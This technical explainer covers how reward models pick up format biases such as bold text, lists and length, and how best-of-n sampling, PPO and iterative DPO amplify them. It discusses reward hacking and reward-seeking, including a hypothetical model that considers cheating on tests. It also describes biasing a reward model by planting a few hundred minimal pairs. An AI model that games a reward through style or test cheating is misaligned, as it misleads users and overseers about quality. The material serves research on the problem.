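# Reward hacking through surface features: how best-of-n sampling and online iterative DPO exploit reward-model biases

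## Background: reward models and the methods that optimize against them

Developers build a chat model in stages. A base language model first learns to predict text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to answer a question instead of continuing it. In preference tuning, developers then adjust the model toward answers that people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He also describes a newer stage in which a program checks whether mathematics or code is right. RLHF was most of what people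 discussed in early 2023, but it is now one part of the process.

Suppose a user asks for five countries whose names begin with S. One answer is a plain line, "Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Syria, Serbia". Another gives the same names as a numbered list, each in bold. A reward model gives each answer a score, and nothing in its design makes the two scores equal. Bold text, lists, emojis and padding are surface features, properties of an answer that can change while its content stays the same. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) includes an even simpler example, in which the prompt asks for the category of a headline about a Banksy exhibit. Both answers are "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one is in bold.

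### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another language model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that pairs are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one an absolute score. Ranking several answers to the same prompt produces many pairs at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

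Turning choices into scores takes a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A leads by one point and 88 percent if A leads by two. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers A. Adding ten to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

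To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place an output that produces a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing this log-likelihood:

sum over all pairs of log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change its weights much more than pairs in which the preferred answer already leads by a wide margin, which add almost nothing to the training signal.

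The formula has no term for correctness or helpfulness, which affect the score only so far as they help to predict the labels. Formatting can affect it in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, works through a simplified case in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose one feature measures bold text. If preferred answers contain more bold text than rejected ones, and the other features do not fully account for the difference, the regression gives bold text a positive weight. This happens if the labellers liked bold text, but also if they never noticed it and the better answers happened to come from models that use a lot of it. An answer with bold text will then outscore an otherwise identical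 answer without it.

The reward model's score is a proxy for true quality, meaning how good the answer really is for the user, which nobody observes directly. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two to the labels, which come from a small group of labellers rather than from the real users developers care about. In the example of the five countries, the answers have about the same true quality, so any difference in score is error. Researchers call this error format bias, the tendency of a judge to score an answer higher for its formatting when the content is the same. A judge should sometimes reward formatting, since a numbered list helps someone who has to carry out nine steps in order. Format bias is a problem because it raises the score whether or not the formatting helps.

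### The objective and its exact solution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Seen this way it is a policy, written π(y | x). The obvious goal would be a policy whose answers have the highest average reward, but that goal has a bad solution. The policy would put all its probability on whichever answer scores highest, including answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the score is least trustworthy. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π₀, which is usually the model as it stood before preference tuning:

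average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in its answers.

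This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so in practice developers only approximate this policy, but the formula still shows what training moves toward.

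For the two lists of countries, Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of the formatted answer against the plain one by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in their reward scores. If a reward model with a mild format bias predicts that a judge would pick the formatted version 55 times in 100, the gap is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the value that Dong and colleagues use, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the reference model formats one in five such answers, the ideal tuned policy formats about 65 percent of them. The 55 and the one in five are invented, but a small β will magnify any small bias in this way.

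The penalty offers little protection here because it depends only on distance from the reference model, not on whether the change improves the response. The reference model already writes bold text and lists fairly often, so a policy can make them common with a modest multiplier and stay close to the reference model. An answer with an insight that the reference model produces once in a million attempts needs an enormous multiplier before users ever see it. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that changing the format is usually easier than improving the quality of the response.

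### Best-of-n sampling and PPO

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model and requires no training of the policy. The system draws n answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model with access to a web browser, used 4, 16 or 64 answers. Each query takes more computation, because the system generates n answers to return one, and the reward model scores a new set of samples each time.

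Users nonetheless receive a different mix of answers from the one the policy writes, so best-of-n behaves like a new policy. Its KL divergence from the old one is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. Formatting can change a lot even when this divergence is small. Suppose again that one answer in five has a list and that the answers are otherwise equally good. A batch of eight contains at least one list 83 percent of the time, and best-of-n will then return a list even if the reward model scores lists only a hundredth of a point higher. Real answers differ in quality, so the format bonus is only one of the things that determine which answer scores highest.

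Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a chat model, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes answers more probable if they did better than expected and less probable if they did worse. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected result. The updated policy writes the next batch, so PPO uses fresh samples throughout training.

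PPO's distinctive feature is that it limits each update. The algorithm compares the new probability of a choice with the old one and gives no credit for pushing the ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point, so developers also use the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes applying this penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to mitigate overoptimization, where more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. This setup uses a lot of memory because the policy, value function, reward model and reference model must all be loaded together.

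### DPO, offline and in rounds

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same objective without a reinforcement learning step. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution given above and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The awkward term Z(x) appears once for each answer and cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a formula for the judge's choices that contains only the policy and the reference model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss to minimize is:

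−log σ( β log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) )

DPO uses the same kind of classification loss that trains a reward model, but it adjusts the weights of the chat model itself. Each update is meant to make the preferred response, A, more probable relative to the rejected response, B, and the update is stronger for pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks incorrectly. If A and B differ only in bold text, the model can learn only about bold text from that pair.

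The DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the answers, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts among the method's advantages. The answers can come from the policy, a stronger model or an old public dataset. In offline DPO, developers gather a fixed set of pairs before training and use only those. A reward model may have labeled the pairs, but the method is still offline because answers that the policy generates during training are never judged. Dong and colleagues object that a finite set of pairs cannot cover the space of possible answers, and that the tuned policy may end up far from the data it learned from.

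Online iterative DPO addresses this objection by training in rounds. In the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the current policy generates eight answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. DPO then trains the policy on all the pairs collected so far, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round. The recipe calls for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The policy therefore gets fresh samples once per round, whereas PPO gets them with every batch. The reward model stays the same throughout. Generating and labelling the answers takes a lot of computation, which is the reason *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) gives for seeking an offline substitute.

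How far a policy can drift in this recipe depends partly on which model the penalty is measured from. Dong and colleagues use the original model in every round. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes iterative methods in which the current policy becomes the new reference model at the start of each round, and Zhang and colleagues do the same in their online runs. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. With the invented figures from before, the ideal solution in each round would multiply the odds of formatting by 7.4, so three rounds would multiply them by roughly 400.

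### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend, but writers disagree about whether it must also cause harm. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply the term where optimization raises the proxy reward while degrading the true objective. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, requires only that the actions be unintended and lead to high reward. By his definition, a policy that bolds phrases to raise its score is reward hacking even if readers are no worse off. The looser definition suits formatting better because it separates two questions that need different evidence: whether a policy picked up a feature because it scores well, and whether users have lost anything by it.

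Neither definition requires a model to scheme, although the word "hacking" also suggests that it does. Meinke, a safety researcher at Apollo Research, wrote his note in December 2026 because he kept meeting people who confused reward hacking with reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Each can occur without the other. His example of hacking alone is a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, and had no concept of a reward model. For seeking alone, he imagines a coding model that sees how to pass some tests by cheating, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and so does the work properly.

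*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction measurable by defining reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. The paper notes that a model can instead hack out of a narrow habit, such as always adding the line of code that makes testing software skip a difficult test.

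Heavy formatting can come about in the same way, without the model having any idea of a grader. Best-of-n is the clearest case, because the policy never receives the scores. A separate program ranks the finished answers and discards most of them. PPO and DPO do change the policy, by raising the probability of text that scored well or won its comparison. If that text contained many bold phrases, the policy produces them more often.

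That account is sufficient, but it may not be right for every model. Meinke thinks that current models are "pretty convergently reward-seeking", and a reward-seeking model that expected a grader to favour lists would write lists too, so the lists alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Once the grader is gone, a habit that training has selected should persist wherever prompts resemble the training prompts, while a reward-seeking model might stop writing lists as soon as it expected nobody to score them.

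## How judges and reward models come to favour bold text and lists

A policy can learn formatting from a reward model only if the reward model scores formatted answers higher. This is hard to check with ordinary answers, because those with bold text and lists also tend to be longer and may come from better models. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using minimal pairs, two answers that are identical except for one feature. If a judge consistently chooses the bold version of the same words, the bold text must be the reason.

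### Win rates on minimal pairs

The prompts came from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Seven open chat models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, wrote the answers. For each pattern, the researchers picked 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it. Then they counted how often each judge chose the version with the pattern, with a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge should score about 50 percent, but with 200 pairs its score could easily fall anywhere from 43 to 57 percent by chance, so small departures from 50 are weak evidence of bias.

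These are the win rates of the formatted version, in percent, for four of the judges:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 |

The researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model, to compare the two answers. The other three are reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80 percent of pairs, called 19 percent a tie and chose the plain version in 1 percent. Its figure for lists is less certain because the paper's separate count of wins and ties gives a different number, 71 percent, but both are well above 50 percent.

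FsfairX, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, almost always chose answers with bold text and almost never chose those with emojis. Avoiding emojis is as much a format bias as favouring bold text. Both biases run in the same direction as the 700,000 preference pairs used to train the model, but the differences in that data are tiny. Bold text appears in 2.40 percent of the preferred answers and 1.74 percent of the rejected ones, while emojis appear in 0.49 percent and 0.61 percent.

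A reward model can favour formatted answers more consistently than its training labels do, partly because a win rate records how often the formatted version wins, not by how much. In an idealized example, the model's only input is whether an answer contains bold text, and no training pair has bold text in both answers. Where bold text appears, it is in the preferred answer 58 percent of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives bold text a weight of log(58/42), or about 0.3 points. If the model also scored other features, differences in those could easily outweigh 0.3 points in an ordinary pair. But a minimal pair differs only in bold text, so the model scores the bold version higher every time, even though the bold answer was preferred in only 58 percent of the training pairs where bold text appeared.

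The 95.5 percent for FsfairX therefore means that bold text earns a consistent bonus, but we can't determine from minimal pairs whether that bonus is large enough to make a worse answer score higher than a better one.

ArmoRM scores an answer on several qualities separately, then combines the scores. Zhang and colleagues credit this design with reducing format bias. The model's results for lists and emojis are close to even, but its result for bold text is the most lopsided in the table.

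OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers had fine-tuned to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. It prefers bold text less strongly than FsfairX does, but its preference for lists is stronger, at 84 percent compared with 68.5 percent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in policy training, where removing one bias from the reward can shift optimization onto another.

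### When bold text reverses a ranking

Minimal pairs hold content fixed, so they can't show whether formatting ever outweighs content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which it did for GPT-4. In one, the prompt asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Responses A and B both divide 60 by the tangent of 22 degrees and arrive at about 148.5 metres. B is slightly more rigorous, with labelled variables and more formal notation, and GPT-4 at first ranked it higher. The researchers then put parts of A in bold, and GPT-4 ranked A above B, although A's explanation and arithmetic had not changed.

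B's lead was small to begin with, and a student might prefer A's simpler steps. In the other, more substantial example, the prompt asks what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be. A offers a handful of imagined scenarios, while B draws on religious and literary sources. GPT-4 preferred B until A was given numbered items and bold labels, although the formatted version of A, as printed, lacks a sentence that the plain version has. The examples show that formatting can outweigh a modest difference in content, but the researchers don't report how often it does.

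### Votes on Chatbot Arena

For human judges, Zhang and colleagues use votes from about 50,000 Arena comparisons rather than minimal pairs. Bold text appears in 7.61 percent of the answers that users preferred and 4.54 percent of those they rejected. Lists appear in 38.84 percent of preferred answers and 31.67 percent of rejected ones. These are only correlations, and they could arise simply because stronger chatbots format more. The preferred answers were also about 32 words longer on average.

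The gap is much wider for GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each chatbot's answers with answers GPT-4 wrote. Bold text appears in 42.76 percent of the preferred answers and 16.78 percent of the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference for such features is typically stronger than people's. That may be right, but the two collections contain different answers from different chatbots, so the gaps are not directly comparable. If GPT-4's reference answers use a lot of bold text and usually won, the AlpacaEval gap partly reflects who wrote the winning answers.

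The gap also varies widely for the same judge. In UltraFeedback, another public dataset, GPT-4 rated each answer on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and the average rating determined which answer was preferred. Bold text appears in 3.15 percent of the preferred answers and 2.62 percent of the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking about specific qualities reduced the influence of format on the label.

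### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

UltraFeedback was therefore a reasonable dataset for testing how a reward model learns a preference from its training data. Zhang and colleagues selected 71,600 pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point, and deleted the samples that contained the formatting under study to create a baseline. They then added a small number of minimal pairs, always labelling the formatted version as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture for one pass, starting from the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested it on the same 200 pairs per pattern as before.

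| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51 |
| 0.14% | 61 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66 | 74 |
| 0.70% | 88 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

Each row counts pairs of one kind only, so the bold and list figures come from separate reward models. The shares correspond to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. Most of the increase in the preference for lists came with the first 100 pairs, whereas the preference for bold text rose slowly and then jumped somewhere between 250 and 500. Each figure is based on only 200 test pairs, so the exact shape of either curve is unreliable, but the overall rise is far too large to be noise. The researchers also trained one reward model to favour both patterns, using twice as many list pairs because bold text otherwise tended to dominate. That model chose bold text in 83 percent of pairs and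 lists in 80 percent.

Why should 500 pairs count for so much among 71,600? The training rule explains it. Take the same weighted sum of features as before, and let d be the amount by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one on a particular feature. For each pair, gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weight of that feature as follows:

change in weight = η × (1 − σ(gap)) × d

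Here gap is the preferred answer's lead in score, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of every step.

The two answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, such as accuracy, tone, length and vocabulary, so training on the pair changes many weights at once. Other pairs change some of the same weights in the opposite direction, which cancels much of the effect. In a planted pair, d is zero for everything except bold text, so training changes only the weight for bold text. Neither answer in a filtered pair has any bold text, so d is zero for that feature, and the tens of thousands of filtered pairs leave its weight unchanged. All 500 planted pairs raise it. The increases get smaller as the weight grows, but nothing in the data reverses them or sets an upper limit.

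The steps are also large at first, because two answers that differ only in bold text start with nearly equal scores. The factor 1 − σ(gap) is then about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for a pair where the model already scores the preferred answer three points higher.

On this account, the reward model is more vulnerable than "less than 1 percent" suggests. Adding ten times as much filtered data would shrink the planted share to 0.07 percent, but in this simplified model the weight for bold text would be just as high. The weight depends on the number of planted pairs and the absence of pairs that contradict them. A dataset with plenty of bold text in its rejected answers would be much harder to bias this way.

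A real reward model has no single weight for bold text, so training on other pairs can still change how it scores formatting. But bold text is about as easy to detect as any feature, because a reward model reads the Markdown source of an answer, where a bold phrase has two asterisks on each side. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting those double asterisks. Detecting a factual error, by contrast, takes knowledge of the subject.

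One weakness of the experiment is that the same editing procedure produced both the planted pairs and the test pairs, so a reward model could have learned some trace of the editing, such as an awkward join where a list used to be. However, policies tuned with these reward models produced more bold text and lists, which suggests that the reward models did favour the formatting itself.

#### What filtering leaves behind

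The baseline reward model, trained with no planted pairs, still chose bold text in 57.5 percent of tests (115 of 200). Zhang and colleagues count this as a remaining bias and conclude that deleting formatted answers is not enough. One plausible source is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of bold text before it was trained as a reward model.

But the leftover bias is weak evidence on its own. An unbiased judge would stray that far from 50 percent about one time in 25. Elsewhere in the same paper, a reward model trained without any pairs containing bold text or lists chose bold text 49 percent of the time, so it showed no bias toward bold text. A stronger objection to filtering is that deleting those pairs removed 57 percent of the training data.

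The bias was much worse in a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs, which chose bold text 89 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent. The slight imbalance already in the data produced as strong a preference for bold text as 500 planted pairs did.

The same reasoning suggests including minimal pairs labelled as ties, which would supply the counterexamples that were missing for the planted pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) summarizes a proof along these lines by Moya and colleagues. In a simplified model, preference training picks up irrelevant features either because they are more common on average in preferred answers or because they are correlated with features that matter. Adding pairs of equal quality that differ only in the irrelevant features provably reduces the problem, without making the model worse at learning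 the features that matter.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

None of this shows whether the reward models differ from people, since UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 and the Arena votes are only correlational. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, put the same pairs to both. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers five features:

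- length, meaning extra words that add no information
- structure, such as lists in place of prose
- jargon that the question does not call for
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the answers because features like vagueness are harder to remove than asterisks. Rewriting may introduce accidental changes that a judge might respond to, so GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, since both had been rewritten by GPT-4o. The appendix prints an instruction to remove flattery where the instruction to remove structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the structure pairs harder to check.

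The study used 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority view of three people decided each pair. These people were crowd workers, except for vagueness, where the questions were technical and the researchers judged the pairs themselves. The study compared the human judgements with those of four reward models and three chat models. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. The chat models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs.

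Unlike the other features, structure appealed to reward models and people about equally. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5 percent of pairs and disagreed with people in only 12.6 percent. They chose the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people did so in 33.7 percent. For jargon the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. The reward models also chose vague answers about 61 percent of the time, and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs.

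People overwhelmingly preferred answers that GPT-4o had reorganized to be more structured, which is experimental evidence that the Arena votes could not provide. A reward model that chose lists exactly half the time would count as unbiased on the minimal-pair test, but it would predict these people's choices poorly. Whether readers' liking for structure should count as a bias is a separate question, and it matters a good deal for public rankings that depend on their votes.

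Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. In these pairs, labellers had chosen the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time. In the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The researchers take this to mean that training magnifies slight patterns in the data.

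Some magnification is expected, because human choices are noisy and a reward model applies the same small bonus every time. That could explain how a 65.5 percent tendency becomes an 89.5 percent one. It cannot explain why length had a correlation of −0.09 with people's choices but +0.67 with the reward model's. The correlation with length was about the same in the training pairs as in people's choices on the test pairs, so the model would not have learned to favour long answers from a simple tally of the labels. The preference may have come from the underlying language model or from features that tend to accompany length.

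Their fix nearly reverses the planting experiment. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average difference between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

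The averages hide differences between features. Disagreement fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and both 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −17.8 to +11. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, though both increases are small enough to be noise. A rise for structure makes sense, since the reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and the new examples taught them to do so less.

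Reducing a bias also took more data per point than introducing one. About 500 pairs shifted the preference for bold text by 30 points, while 1,000 examples lowered the preference for longer answers by about 15. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the training rule points to one possible reason. The altered answer and the answer it was paired with still differed in content, so only part of the training signal applied to the feature that the researchers wanted to suppress.

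### Reward models in 2026

Most of the reward models above date from 2024. Newer work often uses RM-Bench, a test that sets formatting against correctness. As Wang and colleagues explain in *Patterning in Practice*, each item has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, and the incorrect answer has it on the Hard split. A reward model that judged only content would do about equally well on both.

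Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the Skywork pairs, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. It scored 87.6 percent on Easy, 70.6 percent when the styles matched, and 42.4 percent on Hard. On Hard it did worse than chance, choosing the wrong, more elaborate answer more often than the right, plainer one. The answers differ in length as well as Markdown, so bold text and lists account for only part of the gap between Easy and Hard.

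Changing a reward model's internals gives more direct evidence that formatting affects the score. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies internal features that respond to formatting and suppresses them during scoring. According to figures quoted by Wang and colleagues, this raised one reward model's accuracy on Hard by 10.3 points and lowered it on Easy by 5.5, so some of the Easy score had evidently come from formatting. Accuracy barely changed where the styles matched.

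Careful data selection can close most of the gap. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 used people and language models to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues report that the best model in the series scores 97.6 percent on Easy and 93.5 percent on Hard. Learning from preference pairs therefore doesn't have to produce a strong format bias, although few developers can afford selection on that scale.

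Smaller and older models still do badly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *BiasReducer*, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model scored only 60 percent on the Hard split. They also collected Arena votes in which the user chose the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. The reward models matched the user's choice between 20 and 51 percent of the time, with the small Skywork model at 23 percent.

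Those very poor figures come from votes selected because people went against the usual pattern. If most users like longer and more formatted answers, even a reward model that predicted votes as well as possible would get many of these wrong. The test shows that the models rely on style when it conflicts with the user's choice, but not that they rely on it more than the average voter does.

The leading models have also acquired biases in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the Skywork-V2 model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer averaging 477 words. An older reward model favoured wordiness, as expected. Several of the newer ones penalized it, and sometimes picked a concise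 wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attributed this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

Other surface features affected the scores too. When a correct answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five models also scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This bias is harder to isolate than one towards bold text, because removing a writing style means changing the words.

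Even the benchmarks that developers use to check their reward models contain formatting cues. Zhang and colleagues found few in the original RewardBench, where pairs rarely had bold text in only one answer. Its successor, RewardBench 2, seems to have more. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of that benchmark for shortcuts, meaning features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones without reference to their content. Length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer in the Focus subset, and Markdown headings were an important cue in the factual accuracy subset. A reward model that penalised long, heavily formatted answers could therefore do well on Focus without judging their content.

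## Best-of-n sampling with a reward model that likes formatting

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights, so if the answers it returns have more formatting than the policy's ordinary answers, the selection must be the cause. Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect with the reward models from their planting experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and about 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, a reward model chose one of n answers, with n ranging from 1 to 256. The researchers sampled at temperature 1.0, where the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so answers to the same prompt could differ in layout as well as content.

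The experiment used four reward models to select responses: a baseline trained without planted pairs, and three trained with planted pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both. With the reward model biased toward both, the share of selected responses containing bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent as n grew from 1, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. At n = 1 there is only one response to select, so the lower figures show how often Llama uses each format without selection. Neither rise is likely to be due to chance, even if the percentages came from the 805 AlpacaEval prompts alone.

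The other three reward models, including the baseline, also selected responses with more bold text and more lists as n grew. Planted pairs usually made the increase steeper, but the paper plots these results without giving the percentages.

Oddly, answers with lists won more often as the pools grew with the baseline reward model, even though it had shown almost no preference for lists on minimal pairs.

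Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that explains how both can be true. Take a single prompt, and let g be 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for an answer without one. Let U be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question, so that an answer at the 90th percentile has U = 0.9. Then:

share of lists among winners − share of lists among ordinary answers = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

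The term U^(n−1) is the chance that none of the other n − 1 answers scores higher. In a pool of eight, that chance is 48 percent for an answer at the 90th percentile and less than 1 percent for an answer at the median. The covariance is positive whenever answers with lists are over-represented near the top of the ranking, whatever the reason. For example, Llama's answers with lists may rank higher because they are longer or cover more of what the user asked. Minimal pairs remove these differences, but best-of-n selects on all of them at once.

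Some of the rise may therefore be unrelated to format bias, and some may even be a real improvement. The effect of the planted pairs is the gap between a biased reward model's curve and the baseline's, which must be smaller than the full rises of 9.1 and 7.3 points.

Something similar happens in training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes policies that drifted toward lists during RLHF on a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Roughly 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in that dataset were formatted as lists, so comparing those rates would not have predicted the drift.

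### Why formatting is the cheaper route to reward

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to format usually being easier to manipulate than quality. In best-of-n, this has to mean that the pool is more likely to contain a better-formatted answer than a better one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) makes the general point about correctness that best-of-n accuracy cannot exceed the probability that the pool contains at least one correct answer, whichever reward model is used.

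If a share p of the policy's answers has some property, and the samples are independent, a pool of n contains at least one such answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for correct answers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 40 percent of the answers to a prompt are formatted, that 5 percent get a hard question right, and that one in a thousand contains a rare insight. These are the chances that the pool holds at least one of each:

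| Pool size | Formatted (40%) | Correct (5%) | Rare insight (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 99.97% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 96% | 6% |
| 256 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 23% |

Among four sampled answers, at least one is nearly always formatted, but on four prompts out of five none is correct. On those prompts, best-of-n can raise the score through formatting but not through correctness, even if the reward model gives correctness far more weight.

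The argument weakens as the pool grows. A pool of 256 contains about 13 correct answers on average, so the formatted answer has to compete with correct ones. The result then depends on whether the reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The rare insight is still scarce, missing from more than three quarters of pools of that size.

Pools of intermediate size have a different problem, which is that their correct answers are often unformatted. If formatting and correctness are independent, 2 percent of answers are both correct and formatted. A pool of 16 has a 56 percent chance of containing a correct answer, but only a 28 percent chance of containing one that is also formatted. So in about half of the pools with a correct answer, every correct answer is plain, and the pool almost certainly also contains an incorrect, formatted answer.

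Broad improvements require even more samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which each part of an answer contributes separately to the reward. In a long answer, the strong and weak parts tend to average out, so most samples score close to the mean. The number of samples needed for a given gain over the mean therefore grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

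Suppose each step of a proof is correct 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. About six attempts give an even chance of getting at least one ten-step proof with no mistakes. For a twenty-step proof, the same chance requires about 60 attempts.

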